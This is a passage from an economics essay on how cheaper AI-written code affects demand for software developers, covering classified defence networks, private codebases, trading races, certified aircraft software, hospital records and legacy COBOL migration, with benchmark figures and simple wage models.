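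The War Department, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, gives a more positive account, saying that more than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil in its first five months and deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents". The two accounts may describe different things, since "agent" may mean either a chatbot with saved instructions or a program that can act on other systems. If the department's staff are making these tools themselves, the tools create little work for professional developers.

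By early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was already running on classified networks as part of Maven, Palantir's military data-analysis system. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 1 May it announced agreements with seven other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, and added Oracle later that day. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) explains that the agreements cover networks for secret data, known as Impact Level 6, and the most highly classified systems, informally called Impact Level 7.

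The announcement did not include a date for the models' availability. By September, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models. Maven users were already working with newer versions of ChatGPT and with Grok. Capable models have therefore reached at least some classified networks. But Michael was describing military users, not programmers, and a tool that helps an analyst summarise reports may not help a developer change and test a secret program.

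The Pentagon's software rules also limit how far costs can fall. Developers may not put non-public code into unapproved AI tools. They must treat AI-written code as "unverified input" and give it the same review and security tests as any other code. A person must approve changes to functions that are critical for security or safety, and teams must record which models they used. Coding is only part of the cost of software, and the extra record-keeping offsets some of the savings from automating it.

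Better models on these networks will not enlarge the budget or speed up background checks, and they could reduce the number of jobs. A contractor that needs more capacity can wait eight months for a new developer's clearance or give its existing staff an agent that is already on the network. Clearance delays therefore make AI a more attractive substitute for new hires than it is in an ordinary company. People who already have clearances may do well as a result, while the number of cleared jobs stays flat.

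### Code that models have never seen

Most companies' code is secret in a milder sense. A bank or an insurer does not publish its software, so AI companies could not train models on it. Some firms have their own programming languages, such as Goldman Sachs's Slang, for which public examples are scarce. The reasons for some rules in the code may not be written down anywhere. An insurer's program might treat policies sold before 1998 differently because of a court settlement that only two employees remember.

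SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks from the AI company Scale AI, allows a direct test of whether unfamiliar code is harder for agents. According to Scale Labs, it has a public set of 731 tasks from open-source projects and a private set of 276 tasks from the code of 18 start-ups. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* gives these success rates for two leading models of 2025:

| Model | Public code | Private code |
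|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 14.9% |

The private set has only 276 tasks, so chance could explain the gap for Claude, but it is unlikely to explain the gap for GPT-5. The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity, because the start-ups' tasks may have been harder. The public set may also understate the advantage of familiar code, because Scale AI chose projects with licences that should discourage AI companies from training on them.

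Both models are now well out of date. Hanks writes in *SWE-bench Pro* that scores on the benchmark had roughly tripled by August 2026, partly for reasons unrelated to better models, and that OpenAI had withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark after auditing the public tasks. Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, reports that scores still drop on the private set. But Scale's standardised public leaderboard had no entries for Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or several other recent models when Morph checked it on 14 September. There is no like-for-like comparison of these models on public and private code, so the size of the gap today is unknown.

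An agent may not need to have seen a company's code in training, because it can read the code once the company gives it access. The benchmark partly supports this. The agents could read the start-ups' code while they worked, and they succeeded between two thirds and four fifths as often as they did on public code. The company in He and colleagues' study doubled its output on its own private code, but its gains were much smaller in older repositories, where more of the knowledge is likely to be in people's heads.

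An agent also can't learn everything by reading code. It can see that the insurer's program treats old policies differently, but if nobody recorded the court settlement that explains why, it may "fix" the difference as a mistake. A company could write such rules down, and cheap agents give it a good reason to. An in-house language is probably a smaller obstacle, since a manual and many existing programs contain most of what an agent needs. The start-ups in the benchmark are a poor test of either problem, because young companies rarely have decades of forgotten decisions in their code.

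AI lowers the cost of private software, though probably by less than for public code, and by much less in old systems. A company that writes its own software keeps the whole saving and can spend it on more projects, so the Jevons argument may hold reasonably well inside a company with a long list of unbuilt tools. Outsiders can't freely work on this software, because they have to be hired and then learn the code.

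Agents may weaken this last barrier too. A newcomer who once needed six months with a colleague can now ask an agent how the billing system works and where it stores refunds. That would make the company's code easier for others to work on, and so its long-serving developers less scarce. This is plausible, but the benchmark measures only how often agents complete tasks, so it can't show how quickly they teach people.

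### Trading systems

A payroll program is just as useful if every other company has one too, but a trading system makes money for its owner by acting before rivals do. When such systems become cheaper to develop, total spending on them can rise without much added benefit to the public.

The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim documented an extreme case in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). They studied a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York, both of which track the S&P 500 share index. When the price of one jumps, the other should follow almost at once. The first trader to react can trade at the old price and make a nearly risk-free profit, and everyone else gets nothing.

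Firms spent heavily to be first. One company laid a new cable between Chicago and New York for about $300 million, which cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical duration of an opportunity fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the typical profit per opportunity hardly changed. Competition made the profits harder to win but did not eliminate them. Budish and colleagues put them at roughly $75 million a year for this one pair of investments.

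In the model, firms keep joining the race until their total spending on speed equals the prize. If a trading opportunity is worth $10 million a year and each competing firm has to spend as much on its system as the others do, firms join until their combined spending reaches $10 million a year.

| Annual cost per firm | Firms that compete | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| $15 million | 0 | $0 |
| $5 million | 2 | $10 million |
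| $2 million | 5 | $10 million |
| $1 million | 10 | $10 million |

When the cost of a system falls from $15 million to $5 million, total spending rises from zero to $10 million. Further cost cuts attract more competitors, but total spending can't exceed the prize. Developers therefore get one increase in paid work, and later savings on code don't add to the money available to pay them.

Ordinary investors pay for the race. Firms that offer to buy and sell shares know that faster rivals will sometimes trade with them at out-of-date prices, so they protect themselves by offering everyone slightly worse prices. In return, prices in New York catch up with those in Chicago a few thousandths of a second sooner. In a later study of the London Stock Exchange, Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill found that such races made up about a fifth of trading in the largest British shares. They estimated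 that winning these races was worth around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

Those measurements cover only trading, and most predate coding agents, so the claim that AI will draw more firms into such races is a prediction. Much of the money also goes on cables, radio links and specialised chips, and cheaper code does not reduce that spending. Many trading systems also do more than race. For example, a fund that predicts corn harvests better than anyone else makes the price of corn more accurate, which helps farmers decide what to plant.

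Cheap development could also reduce the profit from secret software. If a coding agent can find a profitable pattern in public data, dozens of firms with the same agent can find it too, and their trades will soon remove the profit. The remaining advantage would come from data, ideas or equipment that rivals can't get. People who supply those could earn enormous sums, but there would be few of them, since hiring ten times as many people to find the same secret doesn't make it ten times as valuable.

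### Skills that only one employer can use

Secrecy can make a developer almost impossible to replace and still leave that developer with little bargaining power. Suppose an engineer is the only person who understands a trading firm's in-house pricing language. The engineer's work is worth $400,000 a year to the firm, but any other employer would pay only $150,000 because no one else uses the language. Pay could settle anywhere between those amounts. The firm could offer $180,000, and the engineer would have no better option elsewhere.

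The engineer can threaten to leave, and their departure would cost the firm far more than a raise. But the engineer would also lose $30,000 a year by leaving, so the threat may not be convincing. If an agent learns the language well enough to cut the engineer's value to $200,000, the most the firm would pay falls by half, while the engineer's outside offers stay the same.

A worker with a security clearance can move between organisations within the War Department after an approval that takes about two days, so several contractors can compete for the same person. ClearanceJobs reports that an unresolved security query can still block a move for much longer. Knowledge of a particular secret programme is harder to take to a new job than the clearance, because the next employer may not need it and the developer may not be allowed to discuss it.

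The case of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer at Goldman Sachs, shows how hard it can be to separate the skills a programmer can take to a new job from an employer's secrets. According to the appeals court's 2012 ruling in *United States v. Aleynikov*, he earned $400,000 a year working on the bank's high-frequency trading system. In 2009 a start-up hired him for over $1 million to help build its own. Before leaving Goldman, he copied a large amount of its source code, and a jury convicted him of stealing it. The appeals court overturned the conviction because the federal laws he was convicted under did not cover what he had done.

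The start-up's offer suggests that experience with a secret system can be worth far more to a rival than to the current employer, but only if the worker can legally use it. Trading firms often bar people who leave from working for competitors for months, sometimes on full pay, and by then some of what they know is out of date. It therefore matters to developers choosing a job how much of what they learn there would be useful, and legal to use, elsewhere.

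## Software that law or contract requires

When a law, regulator or contract requires a system, a lower price gives the buyer little reason to order more of it. A tax authority, for example, has to calculate tax whatever the software costs, whereas a trading firm can stop building software when the profits run out. The Jevons argument is therefore weak for mandated software, unless cheaper compliance leads governments to require more. But developers may keep much of this work for some time, because the rules often require checks that cost about the same however cheap the code is.

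### When the amount is fixed

Suppose a law requires each of 1,000 hospitals to have one records system. If the price halves, they still buy 1,000, so the price elasticity of demand, ε, is zero. In Bessen's model, doubling developers' productivity then halves the number of developers. Under the Hicks–Marshall rule, cheaper AI also reduces the demand for human work when ε is zero, unless AI can't replace people at all.

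Contracts can have the same effect as laws. Shops that take card payments have to meet the card companies' security standard, even in places where no law requires it.

Many mandates also specify how people must check the software, which limits the savings. If writing code is 10% of the cost and becomes ten times cheaper, the cost-share formula gives 0.9 + 0.1/10 = 0.91, so the total cost falls by only 9%. The table starts with 100 developers and again assumes that AI does its share of the work at a tenth of the old cost.

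| Share of the work AI does | Developers needed, amount fixed | Developers needed, ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 104 |
| 60% | 40 | 128 |
| 90% | 10 | 121 |

A rule that keeps people doing 90% of the work saves most of the jobs when demand is fixed, but prevents most of the possible job growth when demand is elastic.

Demand for mandated software is rarely completely fixed. A mandate usually sets a minimum, and a hospital may want more than that. Lower costs can also bring in new buyers, such as a small drone maker that could not afford to certify its software before. An ε near zero describes organisations that already have to comply better than it describes these new buyers.

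### Hospital records

The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act of 2009 led most American hospitals to replace paper records with electronic ones. From 2011 the government paid hospitals that used a certified system in specified ways, and from 2015 it reduced Medicare payments to those that didn't, though the law did not strictly require hospitals to switch. The Congressional Budget Office expected the programme to cost about $30 billion. In federal surveys, the share of hospitals with at least a basic electronic system rose from about 9% in 2008 to 84% in 2015.

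Some of that growth would have happened anyway. A study in the journal *Health Affairs* compared ordinary acute-care hospitals, which could receive the payments, with other hospitals, which couldn't. Healthcare Dive, a sister site of CIO Dive, reported these results:

| Average annual rise in adoption | Before the payments | After they began |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible hospitals | 3.2 points | 14.2 points |
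| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1 points | 3.3 points |

Annual growth in electronic health record adoption rose by 11 percentage points at hospitals eligible for the payments and by 3.2 at ineligible ones. If growth at eligible hospitals would have risen by the same 3.2 points without the payments, the payments added 7.8 points a year, or 39 of the 71 points those hospitals gained from 2011 to 2015. The National Academy of Medicine's *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* attributes the gains to the act, but this estimate supports that for only a little over half of them. That share is uncertain because the ineligible hospitals were psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals, which have different needs and budgets.

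Hospitals could choose their supplier, negotiate the price and pay for extra features. But to receive the money, they had to buy a certified product and use it for listed tasks, such as entering doctors' orders and sending prescriptions. They also had to meet a deadline, which left them less time to wait for a better product. This may be one reason the researchers still found serious problems with usability and with exchanging data between systems.

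Demand for hospital records systems grew because the government changed the incentives, so the boom is not evidence that hospitals respond strongly to price. The boom also had a natural end, because cheaper code won't persuade a hospital that already has a records system to buy a second. Hospitals may still buy more of the software that works with their records, such as scheduling and analytics programs, which are mostly optional. Rutt's argument that one database creates demand for other programs fits hospitals well.

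### Aircraft software

Aviation authorities in the United States and Europe judge aircraft software against DO-178C, a document that sorts software into five levels by how much harm a failure could do. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, such as flight controls, has the most demanding checks. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) lists the main checks as testing against requirements, structural coverage analysis and traceability. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* adds reviews of the plans and design, and analysis where tests would be inconclusive or too expensive.

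Engineers first review the written requirements and the design. They then write tests for each requirement, run them, and measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. They also record links from each requirement to its code and tests, and from each piece of code back to a requirement. They must justify or remove any code that has no requirement behind it.

At Level A, running every line once is not enough. The tests also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself, a standard called modified condition/decision coverage. Suppose a warning should sound when the aircraft is low and either the landing gear is up or its sensor has failed. Four tests are enough:

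| Test | Low | Gear up | Sensor failed | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in height, tests 1 and 3 only in the position of the gear, and tests 3 and 4 only in the sensor. Trying every combination would take eight tests. With ten conditions it would take 1,024, while this standard can require as few as 11. An agent could write these tests in seconds, but the tests can't show whether the requirement itself was right, such as whether the warning should also depend on speed.

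These checks make certified code expensive. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the verification tool, puts the cost of certifying a complex Level A system at more than $25 million over five or more years. Developers produce only 3 to 12 lines of code a day, at about $100 a line. Typing 12 lines takes minutes, so most of the $1,200 they cost must pay for other work. Ansys, which sells software for this kind of testing, says that checking high-integrity software often takes more than half of a project's budget. Ansys has a commercial reason to stress that cost, but the low daily output also suggests that coding is a small part of the job. The 10% share in the earlier calculation is an assumption, since none of these sources measures it.

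AI-written code has to go through the same process. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) points out that DO-178C requires developers to define and follow coding standards, whether a person or an AI writes the code. One such standard is MISRA C++, a set of rules for using C++ in critical systems.

A change in what authorities accept as evidence can save more money than cheaper coding. A supplement to DO-178C lets mathematical proofs replace some of the structural testing. According to *Software is infrastructure* (2025), Airbus used such proofs instead of traditional unit tests, starting with the A380, A400M and A350. Airbus has not published its savings, but industry surveys report typical savings of 30–50% from this approach. If those savings apply to verification costs, and verification is half of the total cost, the whole project becomes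 15–25% cheaper, compared with 9% if code became ten times cheaper.

Other companies report smaller absolute gains. Dassault Aviation saves about a person-month on each release of its flight software. Collins Aerospace can save hundreds of person-days by automating test cases for large systems.

Proofs may also be the best way to use AI to develop certified software. Certification rules generally require engineers to qualify any tool whose output they rely on without checking, which means demonstrating that the tool works reliably. That is hard for a language model, which may give different answers to the same request. But a much simpler program can check a proof, so engineers could let an agent write the proof and qualify only the checker. This could eliminate much of the verification work without requiring any authority to trust the agent.

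Airlines would be unlikely to order many more planes as a result. If a new airliner costs $10 billion to develop, saving $5 million on a $25 million certification reduces that cost by 0.05%. For a start-up developing a small aircraft, the same saving could decide whether the project goes ahead. New jobs are therefore more likely to come from new manufacturers than from established ones.

### Old government systems

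Governments have to keep paying benefits and collecting taxes while they replace the software that does it. For GAO's *Information Technology* (2025), auditors asked 24 federal agencies which old systems most needed replacing, then picked the 11 most urgent from the 69 named. Eight of those 11 used outdated programming languages, and seven had known security weaknesses. The Treasury's two systems were 59 and 51 years old and used COBOL, a business language from around 1960, and assembly language, which is close to the instructions a processor carries out.

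The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, about 80% of it on running and maintaining existing systems. GAO's *Information Technology* (2023) reported that ten critical systems identified in 2019 cost about $337 million a year to operate. By February 2025, agencies had replaced only three of the ten.

GAO also reports that fewer people have the COBOL and assembly skills needed to maintain these systems, though it gives no figures for their number or pay. Under the wage formula, shrinking supply and steady demand should raise the pay of those who remain. AI could reverse this by helping other developers maintain COBOL programs or by translating the programs into newer languages.

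AI has quickly improved at translating code from one programming language to another. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) had models rewrite working programs in another language and used hidden tests to check whether the new version behaved like the old one. A Google model from February 2026 passed 17% of the tests. By late October, its successor, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 68%, and the leader, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 70%, at a cost of about $46 a program.

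Ten of the 40 original programs were in COBOL. Vals AI's overall score weights every original program equally, so the COBOL results can be calculated from the other published scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra each passed about 70% of the COBOL tests, roughly the same as for modern languages. COBOL therefore doesn't seem to be a special obstacle for the best models. This is somewhat surprising, because models have much less code and documentation to learn from for COBOL than for languages like Python, as OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* explains.

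A tax program that handles 70% of cases correctly is still unusable. Only one model, Claude Fable 5, produced any perfect translations between modern languages, and only 6 out of 120. Agencies would also have to write their own tests, since a 59-year-old system doesn't come with a hidden test set that defines correct behaviour. However, the models worked alone, and a team with a mostly correct translation and time to fix it is in a much better position than one that starts from nothing.

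Reports from projects are encouraging but provide limited evidence. IBM's *Unravelling the past, rebuilding the future, with Bob* (2026) describes how APIS IT, a public IT provider in Croatia, used IBM's AI tool to document jobs from the early 1990s that few people understood. IBM says the work went ten times faster and that operators confirmed the results were accurate, but IBM sells the tool, and documenting a program is only the first step in replacing it. *DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI* (Smith, 2026) reports that the US Department of Transportation made software development more than four times faster. The shorter schedule doesn't show how much labour the department saved, and GAO lists one of the department's systems, already 31 years old, as not due for replacement until 2030.

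Modernisation has a poor record of saving money. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) examined a federal fund that had invested $1.03 billion in 68 projects by June 2025. Agencies expected 24 of these projects to save $1.06 billion and had so far saved $13.5 million, though nearly all of the savings were due in 2027 or later. But of the six completed projects that GAO could judge, four had missed their targets or were not on track to meet them. Officials blamed dropped features and migration costs that were higher than planned. AI could help reduce migration costs.

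Demand for migrating old systems may respond to price even though demand for the systems themselves doesn't. The law requires the Treasury to collect taxes, but the Treasury can put off replacing its COBOL for another year. Because so many old systems still need to be migrated, cheaper migration could lead agencies to start many projects at once, as the Jevons argument predicts.

That boom would be temporary. Suppose an agency has 20 people maintaining an old system, and replacing it takes another 30 people three years. After that, 8 people can maintain the new one. Over ten years the agency needs 206 person-years of work, slightly more than the 200 it would need if it kept the old system. If AI cuts the migration team from 30 to 15, the total falls to 161. Either way, the agency needs more people for three years and then far fewer, and few of the final 8 need to know COBOL.

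### Who keeps the saving

Certification can protect a supplier from competition, on top of the usual switching costs. Suppose an aircraft maker pays $6 million a year for a certified system, which is also what the system costs to supply, and AI then halves that cost. A rival could also supply the system for $3 million a year but would first have to spend $25 million on certification. To recover this over ten years, ignoring interest, it would have to charge at least $5.5 million a year. The existing supplier can therefore charge almost that much.

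If certification cost $10 million instead, the rival could charge $4 million. Cheaper certification can lower prices for mandated software even when cheaper code doesn't. Regulators can also make it easier for customers to leave a supplier. Since the end of 2023, certified record systems in the United States have had to let hospitals export all their patients' data, though moving the data is only part of replacing a system.

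Payments under old contracts can also reduce the savings from replacing software. The Department of Veterans Affairs expected a new identity system to save $210 million, but told GAO in June 2026 that it now expected $35 million. The earlier estimate had left out existing identity-verification licences that the department kept paying for. The case doesn't prove that the supplier overcharged or that the department had no alternative.

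Competitive bidding only partly solves the problem. Agencies competitively awarded 87% of the fund's contract actions that GAO examined. But a supplier that wins fair bidding may face no rivals five years later, when the agency needs changes that only that supplier can make.

When the amount of software is fixed, a price cut creates no jobs. Lock-in therefore determines only whether the buyer or the seller keeps the savings from automation, and a seller that keeps them may share some with employees who are hard to replace.

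### Could cheaper compliance lead to more rules?

The best reply to this pessimistic account is that governments consider cost when they decide how much software to require. A safety check that was once too expensive to impose may become reasonable when agents can do most of the work. Demand could then be elastic after all, because legislators, rather than customers, would respond to the lower price.

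More rules would not necessarily mean more paid work. Suppose a regulator is considering four rules that cost the same to comply with and have annual benefits of $900 million, $500 million, $300 million and $150 million. The regulator adopts each rule whose benefit exceeds its cost.

| Annual cost per rule | Rules adopted | Total spending on compliance |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | 2 | $800 million |
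| $200 million | 3 | $600 million |
| $100 million | 4 | $400 million |

The number of rules doubles while spending on them halves. Spending rises only if the number of rules grows by a larger factor than the cost per rule falls, as with any other product.

Legal requirements for software have grown. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most products that contain software and can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must assess security risks, keep a list of software components and fix vulnerabilities, usually for at least five years. From September 2026, they must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Most of the other requirements apply from December 2027. The act will create a lot of work for people who understand secure software.

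The European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, so cheap AI-written code did not cause it. The Commission estimated that compliance would cost up to €29 billion and that fewer security incidents would save companies €180–290 billion a year. The estimated benefits would have been larger even if compliance had cost five times as much, so the case for the law didn't depend on a fall in the cost of code.

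Cost did influence the details. Most manufacturers can assess their own products instead of paying an outside body, and open-source software that nobody sells is largely exempt. If AI makes independent assessments much cheaper, legislators might require them for more products. That would be a regulatory version of the Jevons paradox, but so far it is only a possibility.

Electronic invoicing is better evidence that lower costs matter over decades. Italy has required it for most domestic sales between businesses since 2019, and in 2025 the EU agreed to require it for cross-border sales between businesses from July 2030. Governments mainly want to reduce tax fraud, but they could hardly have imposed such a rule before small firms had cheap computers and internet access. Technology prices began falling, and governments began worrying about lost tax, long before coding agents existed. The European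 Commission proposed the cross-border rule in December 2022.

Governments can also respond to high compliance costs by cutting rules. In November 2025, as coding agents were spreading, the European Commission proposed simplifying several of its digital laws to reduce the burden on companies. This suggests that regulators do not automatically add requirements whenever compliance becomes cheaper.

AI may also lead to more mandates by causing harm. If companies release large amounts of poorly checked code and it causes serious security failures, legislators may demand more testing and clearer responsibility. Cheap code would then increase mandated work even if compliance had not become cheaper. The high rate of vulnerabilities in code written by unsupervised agents makes this plausible, although better agents could reduce that rate.

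### Skills that keep their value

Writing code from a detailed specification is likely to lose value quickly in regulated industries, because their rules require people to write the precise requirements that a coding agent needs. Following a coding standard such as MISRA C++ is also becoming less of an advantage, since software can already check many of its rules. The same is true of drafting routine tests and linking each one to a requirement.

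Knowing the text of a regulation won't be worth much, because an AI agent can read it. It is harder to know what evidence a particular authority will accept, or when a small change to a program means repeating months of tests. People learn this by taking systems through certification, and few get to do that often. An engineer with that experience can save a company far more time than a fast coder can.

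COBOL specialists are less secure. Their knowledge of the language is losing value as agents become able to read and translate it. They also know why a benefits program treats some claimants differently, which will remain valuable during a migration, but much of that knowledge stops being scarce once somebody has written it down and tested the new system.

When the law requires a named person to take responsibility for a system, that responsibility is the hardest part of the work to automate. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, appoints private engineers who can approve certain technical data on its behalf. Like security clearances, these appointments limit how quickly newcomers can enter the field. But the number of approvals depends on how many systems need them, so it won't grow just because code is cheap. If AI prepares the evidence well, each engineer may also be able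 to approve more systems.

Pay for such work could change sharply. Suppose new rules raise demand for certification specialists by 10%. Few others can qualify quickly, so the elasticity of supply is 0.2, and companies can't do without them, so the elasticity of labour demand is 0.3. The wage formula then gives a pay rise of 10/(0.2 + 0.3), or 20%, compared with 5% if both elasticities were 1. If AI instead reduced the need for them by 10%, pay would fall by 20% under the same formula, unless they could earn more elsewhere.
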